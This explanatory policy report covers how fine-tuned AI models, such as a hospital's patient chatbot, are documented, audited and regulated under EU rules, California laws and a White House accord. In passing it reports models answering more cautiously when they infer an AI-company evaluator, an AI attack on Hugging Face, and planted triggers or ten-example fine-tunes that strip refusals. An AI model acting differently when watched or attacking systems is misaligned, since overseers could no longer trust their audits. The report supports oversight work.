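The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form. The developer records the model's size, uses, training data, computation and energy consumption. Some entries are for companies that build on the model, and others are for authorities that request them. If the developer made the model by fine-tuning another general-purpose model, it names the original and its version. The form has no place for test results. The hospital's supplier is far below the EU's threshold for becoming a provider, so it would not have to complete the form, but it could ask whether the base model's developer has completed one.

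European standards bodies are writing a series of technical standards for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, EN 18286, in July. It sets requirements for a company's quality management, including governance, documentation and control of a system over its lifetime. The standard has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, and the listing gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that these companies meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

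That presumption could help the hospital's supplier, but the standard governs how a company organises its work. Two companies could follow it and still report harmful answers in ways that nobody can compare. CEN-CENELEC expects other standards in the series to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

In the US, NIST published AI 800-2 and the TEVV-Athlon Framework as voluntary draft guidance on testing. In 2025 it also published an outline for a standard on documenting datasets and models, meant as a starting point for the bodies that write formal standards. None of these documents gives the supplier a finished format for reporting its audit results.

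### What the formats lack for a fine-tuned model

A record about a fine-tuned model needs five things that a record about an original model can often do without:

1. The hash of the exact base checkpoint.
2. Results for the base and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, matched prompt by prompt.
3. A record of the fine-tuning data, or at least its hash and sources.
4. Any internal readings, with the same readings from harmless fine-tunes.
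5. A condition that ends the record's validity, such as a new adapter.

The table compares five formats on these points. It covers only items that a format names, because an auditor can add almost anything as free text.

| Format | Base checkpoint | Paired results | Fine-tuning data | Internal readings with controls | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |
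| STREAM | Only the version tested | Only if the developer picks the base for comparison | No | No | No |
| Every Eval Ever | Optional extra detail | Two separate records | Optional extra detail | No | No |
| OSCAL extension | Only the finished weights | Needs a custom measure | Hash of the data | No | Only a schedule for repeats |
| EU documentation form | Name and version | No | Yes | No | No |

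Only *Audit Cards* directly covers when results expire. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to state what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning. By that rule, the base model's published safety results stopped being valid evidence about the chatbot when the supplier trained the adapter. *Evaluation Cards* has a related field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, but the field is voluntary and nobody had filled it in.

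A record can expire reliably only if it gives the date of the test. Every Eval Ever requires the date the record was created but makes the test date optional. A supplier could convert a two-year-old result to this format today, and the record might show only today's date.

The risk manifest links related models in a way that other formats could copy. When a developer makes a small "distilled" model by training it to imitate a larger one, the small model's manifest must point to the larger model's manifest, so that a reader can trace the energy used to train both. If every fine-tuned model had to link to its base in the same way, an auditor could follow the whole chain, provided that each link identified the base by a hash and not just by name.

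No format in the table has a named field for internal readings with their controls. The formats' designers were mostly concerned with test scores, and methods for comparing models' internals are recent. An auditor can put such a reading in a free-text box, but can then easily leave out the harmless fine-tunes that serve as controls.

### A sample record for the hospital

The record below covers one audit result, the comparison on 1,840 general safety prompts. It contains all five missing items. The hashes and some other details are illustrative.

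| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The chatbot gives harmful answers at most 1 percentage point more often than its base |
| Limit set by | The hospital's clinicians, before testing began |
| Model tested | Merged and compressed file, hash c07d… |
| Made from | Base 9f2c… and adapter 41be…, with the merging software and its version |
| Fine-tuning data | 6,000 answers, hash 77e0…; four have no known author |
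| Test | 1,840 prompts, hash b2a9…; one answer each, on 14 September 2026 |
| Settings | System prompt version 4; temperature 0.7; self-harm filter off; base compressed in the same way |
| Scoring | Judge model and version; clinicians checked 200 answers from each model and found similar error rates |
| Paired results | Both safe 1,676; only the chatbot harmful 90; only the base harmful 35; both harmful 39 |
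| Difference | 3.0 points, 95% interval 1.8 to 4.2 |
| Verdict | Fails |
| Internal reading | Words about refusing ranked high for the chatbot, but also for two of five harmless fine-tunes; not used for the verdict |
| Auditor | Independent firm, paid by the hospital; had the weights, the data and access to staff |
| Expires | When the hash of the weights or tokenizer, the system prompt or the filter changes, and in any case after 12 months |
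| Evidence | File of all 3,680 answers, hash e61f… |

The four counts under "Paired results" are more useful than the verdict because anyone can use them to recalculate both models' rates, the difference and its interval. A regulator that preferred a limit of five points could apply it without asking the auditor for anything, and the chatbot would pass.

The entry for the internal reading includes an unhelpful result. If auditors could leave the entry blank whenever the controls gave the same alarm, readers would see only the readings that looked convincing. The record should also list any internal method the auditor tried without finding anything.

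The expiry rule works only if somebody checks it. The hospital could have its server compare the hash of the file in use with the one in the record each time the chatbot starts, and alert staff if they differ. The server should check the system prompt and the filter in the same way.

### The same result in two formats

The next table shows how the auditor could enter this result in Every Eval Ever and in the OSCAL extension. Words in code type are the formats' field names.

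| Part of the result | Every Eval Ever | OSCAL extension |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `model_info`: one record for the chatbot and another for the base | `target_type`: model |
| Measurement | `evaluation_results`: 0.070 and 0.040, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.005 | Observation: an increase of 0.030 |
| Meaning | `lower_is_better`: true | `operator` and `threshold`: at most 0.01 |
| Reason for the limit | `additional_details` | `threshold_justification`: decision by the clinicians |
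| Settings | `generation_config`: temperature 0.7 | Description of the observation |
| Who tested it | `evaluator_relationship`: third party | Description of the observation |
| Verdict | None | Finding: not satisfied |
| Next step | None | Risk entry, with a task to retrain and retest |
| Individual answers | `detailed_evaluation_results`: a file of 1,840 rows for each model | Attached as evidence |

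Each record in Every Eval Ever describes one model, and the format does not require a link between the chatbot's record and the base model's, so readers must reconstruct the comparison. A reader who finds both records but has only the two rates and their standard errors can calculate only the wider, unpaired interval of 1.5 to 4.5 points. The chatbot fails under either interval, but in a closer case a reader using the wider one could miss a real decline. Calculating the narrower interval requires the individual answers, which the format makes optional but an auditor of a fine-tuned model should always supply.

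The OSCAL extension records the comparison and the verdict but not the uncertainty, because none of its 16 new properties is for an interval. If the chatbot had been 1.1 points worse than its base model, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.3, the finding would still be "not satisfied", the same as for a clear failure. The software's library has 104 measures, mainly for fairness, privacy, data quality and performance, so the auditor would probably have to write a new one for a paired safety comparison.

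The two formats therefore work better together. The auditor could store the answers and settings in Every Eval Ever and the limit and verdict in OSCAL. Putting the same file hash in both would let a reader check that they describe the same chatbot. This takes little extra work if a program fills in both from the sample record.

### The argument over standardising now

Supporters of a common format argue that working without one is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs already in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they call that estimate conservative. A fixed format also lets a program reject a record that lacks a required field before a person reviews it. An authority that received 500 audits of fine-tuned models could sort them by how much safety declined, which it could not do if each audit were organised differently.

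Wasi and colleagues add a precedent from privacy law, where companies used an existing security standard, ISO 27001, to turn the duties in the EU's data protection rules into procedures that an auditor could check. They also say the comparison has limits, because ISO 27001 governs how a company manages information, while a record of a model's behaviour has to cover answers that vary between runs and may change in a new setting.

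Critics worry that a template rewards form-filling. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report that says nobody reviewed the audit, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. This is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a supplier could advertise a perfect score for a badly designed audit. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to game audits, and McCaslin and colleagues restrict STREAM to the quality of the reporting. Yoo's experiment with readings from the wrong passage also showed that a long list of evidence is not a sign of quality.

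People may also fill in the easy fields and skip the useful ones. Every result in the shared database includes the model's name, but fewer than a quarter include the temperature setting. The project accepts partial records because strict rules would have excluded most existing results. A regulator, however, can refuse an incomplete record, and the supplier will have to complete it.

A second worry is that a template written today will preserve today's methods. If a regulator had made the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment compulsory in 2025, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code would have had excellent records, and the template would have had no field for the rise in discrimination. Existing formats already favour familiar methods. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format works best for tests of single text models and only partly supports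 images, human ratings and groups of models working together.

Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can capture a standard for their own benefit, tie it to their tools or make it too expensive for small competitors. They want open standards with low-cost software. In late November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed for more openness about how the bodies that write these standards in Europe work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

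The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which leaves some time to design a good standard reporting format. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028. But suppliers are already fine-tuning models, and details that nobody records now, such as the hash of a base checkpoint, may be impossible to recover by then.

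### Can a format leave the limits open?

Supporters reply that a format can fix how people state evidence without fixing what counts as good enough. Wasi and colleagues would leave the limits to each country's laws and standardise only how developers report against them. They would also divide the manifest into versioned modules, so that one part can change without the rest. *Evaluation Cards* does not grade models or set pass marks for them.

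The credit-scoring trial shows that this reply is sound on pass marks, as long as the record contains the measurement as well as the verdict. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues required a ratio above 0.80 between men and women, following a US guideline on employment, but only above 0.50 between age groups. If they had set the age limit at 0.25, the same ratio of 0.286 would have passed, and the file would still have been valid. The format did not prevent a weak limit, but it put the measurement, the limit and the reason for it side by side, so a regulator could apply 0.80 to both groups and see that the model fails on age.

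It is weaker on definitions. For the ratio between men and women, the paper gives 0.818 in its table of results, which passes, and 0.787 in a breakdown by group, which would fail. The figures may come from different samples or different ways of counting, but a program that checks only whether the file is well formed would accept both. The word "harmful" could cause the same problem at the hospital. If one supplier counts a missing warning as harmful and another counts only a dangerous dose, their records will look comparable when they are not. A format has to define each measure, or at least require a link to the definition and to the answers behind the score.

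A format's limits can also act as pass marks, even if its designers did not intend them to. *Evaluation Cards* flags a disagreement between scores only when it exceeds 5%, whatever the size of the test. A rule like that would not flag the chatbot's three-point rise, even though the whole interval is above zero. The choice of compulsory fields has a similar effect, because suppliers will spend their money on the tests the form requires.

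These problems affect some fields of the record more than others. A file hash, a date, a system prompt and the four paired counts mean the same thing whichever safety test is used, so regulators could require them now with little risk of locking in a bad method. Regulators should leave the choice of prompts and judge model to the auditor, but the record should identify both exactly and give the judge's error rates. It is too early to prescribe a method or a scale for internal readings. Free text is enough for now, but it must include what the same method found in the harmless fine-tunes.

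## Who may audit, and when a regulator could rely on the result

The hospital's sample record describes the auditor as an independent firm, paid by the hospital, that had access to the weights, the data and staff. A regulator who checked only the format would accept an equally complete record from another supplier even if its auditor had never tested a language model, had designed the supplier's safety filter, or was competent but had been asked to test the model only on questions about visiting hours.

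In 2026 California passed two laws about who may audit AI models, and six large AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization" (IVO). That deadline is for the rules, and the law sets no date for the first designation. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

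- can assess the risks of an AI model and identify the measurements behind its assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free of the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. For example, the hospital's supplier could agree to pay a flat $50,000 for an audit, but not $40,000 plus another $10,000 for a pass.

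Auditors still have an incentive to be lenient under this rule, because the supplier chooses the auditor and can pick a more lenient one next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment contributed. SB 813 does not require anything similar, although the agency could address the choice of auditor in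 its rules on conflicts of interest.

Applicants must also list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The law sets no minimum success rate for them. A firm's qualifications are a poor substitute for measured results, so the agency could ask each applicant how often its methods find behaviours planted in test models and how often they flag harmless ones.

The agency can suspend or end a designation for misrepresentation, poor documentation, conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

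Two other provisions would reduce costs. The agency must align its rules with existing professional assurance standards as far as practicable. It must also let companies reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, if those reports also meet California's. The hospital's supplier could then submit one paired comparison to several authorities, if each asked about the same file.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so nobody has to hire an IVO, and gives 1 January as the date the law takes effect. An audit may still matter if someone sues over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of a model, which includes fine-tuning. In such a case, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".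 If a patient took a double dose on the chatbot's advice, the supplier could show the court its audit, and the patient's lawyer could point out that the auditor had tested an earlier adapter.

Supporters of the IVO model have hoped for stronger legal protection than California's version offers. Fathom promotes the model, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies volunteering for verification in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Stronger protection would persuade more companies to pay for audits, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them. California's weaker version is therefore safer until the state knows how good its auditors are.

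The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set it up by 1 January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A registered auditor:

- signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law;
- may not seek a job with the company during the audit;
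- may not take the work if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- may not punish employees who report wrongdoing.

A breach can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because their own board supervises them.

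*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the laws, describes AB 1405 as a ban on any unregistered AI audit. The ban is probably narrower. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an unregistered firm could still test the chatbot for the hospital's own purposes. Registration also shows less than designation, because it identifies an auditor without certifying its expertise.

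Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission had to consider licensing only if it favoured such a framework. The state set aside $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would require IVOs to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Illinois, by contrast, ordered large developers to hire auditors before any state had decided which auditors were qualified.

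### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
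2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. However, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

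The wording of the third layer restricts what the auditor will examine. An auditor could confirm that a developer's control works as intended even if the control enforces a lax limit, so the auditor also has to judge whether the limit is strict enough.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the hiring deadline is a month before the standards deadline, an auditor may agree to a scope and a fee before knowing what it has to check.

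Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or choose a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules for the profession, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and worse competitors.

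Both critics have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry rules would bring such firms business and keep rivals out. The gap is still real, because the quoted commitment uses the word "independent" without defining it. The critics' interest is more a reason to be careful about the remedy than to doubt the gap. A rule that only accredited firms may audit could exclude university groups and nonprofits, which developed many of the methods needed to audit a fine-tuned model.

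Good contract terms may not keep an auditor independent for long. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as the companies' own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings, although Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he expects auditors who share an office with the staff to befriend them and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" and expects commercial and political motives to influence what Anthropic removes.

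A model may also behave differently for evaluators inside a company than for ordinary users. The same article describes tests by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred the user worked for an AI company, though the differences were small on average. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing through an ordinary user's account, just as a patient would when using the hospital's chatbot.

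### Credentials that already exist

Auditors in other fields have ways of showing that their work is reliable, and regulators could adopt some of them.

Accountants use ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance about matters other than past financial statements. It covers independence, evidence and quality control, and allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state an opinion, such as "the chatbot met the limit for lethal doses". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the chatbot missed the limit. The two statements are easy to confuse, so a regulator should specify which one it wants for each claim. ISAE 3000 does not determine which prompts to use or how many, so an accountant who follows it would still need somebody who can test a language model.

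ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can obtain a certificate for it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and not any particular adapter. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that issue those certificates, including the competence of their auditors, and a national accreditation body can check a firm against it. That accreditation concerns skill in auditing management systems, so a firm could hold it without ever having compared a fine-tuned model with its base.

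Desai describes a newer product that adds technical tests, offered jointly by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy, with AIUC-1, a certification that tests AI agents every quarter. If the hospital's supplier retrained every month, it could release and replace two of every three adapters between the quarterly tests, so each release would need its own check.

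*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, would grade how much assurance an audit provides. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The institute designed the levels for leading developers, but the principle suits small ones too. At the hospital, a low level of assurance would mean accepting the supplier's word about which file is on the server, while a higher level would mean recomputing the file's hash there without warning.

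A public body can also test models itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with leading developers' models. The regulator then does not need to trust anyone else's report, but it has to employ people who can run the tests.

### Private or public auditors

The case for private auditors is that fine-tuned models appear faster than any ministry can recruit people to audit them, and that these models serve very different purposes. In a private market, one firm could specialise in hospital chatbots and another in debt collection. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would set the required outcomes and licensed firms would compete to verify that models achieve them. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and private firms can assemble and pay such teams more easily than a civil service can.

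Supporters also argue that private auditors have a reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The example only partly supports the argument, because fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

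The case for public auditors is strongest where a mistake would hurt people who had no say in choosing the auditor. A public body does not depend on the company for future work, and it can have legal powers to demand evidence and staff with security clearance to handle it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies generally had a larger role where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the checks were intrusive and the information was sensitive. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence themselves and help to collect it.

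For the most advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need partial or full access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could carry out black-box tests and audits of governance and security. As a first approximation, they estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Their study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure which arrangement works best, so it cannot show that public auditors would find more faults.

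The same factors point to a mixed arrangement for the hospital. A wrong dose can kill, but one chatbot puts fewer people at risk than a model with hundreds of millions of users. The chatbot's base weights are public, so examining them reveals no trade secret. A private auditor could therefore carry out the audit, including the comparison of internals, while a public body retests a random sample of each firm's audits.

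That sample need not be large to expose a careless firm. If a share f of a firm's reports are wrong and the public body can recognise a wrong report by repeating the tests, the chance of finding at least one among k reports is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one report in ten is wrong, the public body has an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong report by retesting 20, and a 96% chance by retesting 30. If one in a hundred is wrong, retesting 20 gives only an 18% chance. Spot checks are therefore suitable for supervising auditors, but a product that could kill someone needs its own check. The public body can also concentrate on clean reports, because an auditor chosen and paid by the supplier has little reason to invent a failure.

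### What an audit costs, and who pays

A thorough investigation can be expensive. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an extract published by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

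An investigator that relies on credits from the company it is investigating may have to stop if the company withdraws them, and may be reluctant to risk losing them next time. The gift does not show that METR's findings were wrong. If the investigator also uses a model related to the one being audited, the two may share blind spots. SB 813's ban on payment that depends on results would not solve either problem. A company could commit the full amount of credits in writing before the work starts, and the auditor could disclose the credits and repeat the most important steps with another developer's model. A central fund, like the one in Gujarat, would remove the auditor's dependence on the company.

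Few fine-tuned models need an investigation on that scale. The hospital's auditor can run an open model with 8 billion weights on rented hardware, and most of the computing would probably be cheap, judging by the prices of the earlier fine-tunes and agent audits. Most of the money would go to the clinicians who label answers and the auditors who trace the data and read the results.

Requiring even ten days of human work on every model would be impossible. For the 113,000 models derived from Qwen, it would take 1.13 million days, or about 5,100 people working for a year. Many of those models are experiments that nobody uses, so an audit requirement should begin when somebody puts a model to use. Desai, whose firm would gain from more auditing, also warns against a process so expensive that small developers cannot take part.

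A regulator could reasonably require a small firm with one adapter to supply the hashes of the base model and adapter, the sources of its data, and a paired comparison on a fixed set of safety prompts. A program can produce most of this in a day. A public body could provide the software and prompts free, and keep some prompts secret for its own retests. Any further requirements should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

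### Three tiers for fine-tuned models

The suggested tiers below depend on the harm a wrong answer could cause rather than the amount of computation used for fine-tuning, because ten training examples can remove a model's refusals.

| Tier | Worst likely result of a wrong answer | Who tests | Evidence | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience | The supplier | Hashes, data sources and a paired comparison, with a signed statement | Retests a random sample |
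| 2 | Loss of money, a job or a service | An outside auditor on a fixed fee | Also tests specific to the use, and a check of the judge model | Checks the auditor's record and retests more often |
| 3 | Death or serious injury | A designated or accredited auditor that has proved its methods on test models, with the regulator approving the choice | Also harmless fine-tunes, a comparison of internals and a search with a measured success rate | Repeats the most important tests on the exact file before accepting the report |

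The regulator cannot set a chatbot's tier from the supplier's description alone, because patients can type whatever they like. A chatbot described as only explaining how to prepare for a scan would seem to belong in tier 1, but some patients will ask it about overdoses. The regulator could ask for a month's questions with the patients' details removed. If 40 of 1,000 questions concern doses and the chatbot answers them, it belongs in tier 3. The supplier could return it to tier 1 by making it pass all such questions to a nurse and showing in tests that it does.

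The chatbot as described, which advises patients about missed tablets, is plainly in tier 3. Suppose the audit takes 30 days of an auditor's time and 10 of clinicians', at $1,200 a day. It would cost $48,000, or $2,400 per hospital if 20 hospitals bought the same chatbot and split the cost. A supplier with only one customer might abandon the chatbot rather than pay for the audit, and the hospital might then use a general chatbot that nobody had tested on its patients' questions. A health authority could prevent that by paying for the first audit from a common fund.

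Monthly retraining would exceed this budget, because twelve full audits a year would cost $576,000. If the regulator had approved a plan for routine updates, as the FDA does for medical devices, the supplier could have one full audit and eleven three-day retests for a total of $87,600. An update trained on four answers from an unknown author, like those in the supplier's current data, would not qualify for a retest, because the retest's fixed prompts are unlikely to find a planted trigger.

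The tiers handle the ten-example attack better than the EU's one-third threshold does, but only when someone has declared a use. A person who posts a harmful adapter online under a false name won't file a record in any tier. The duty then has to fall on whoever deploys the adapter. A hospital that downloaded it, for example, would have to pay for the tier 3 audit before letting patients use it.
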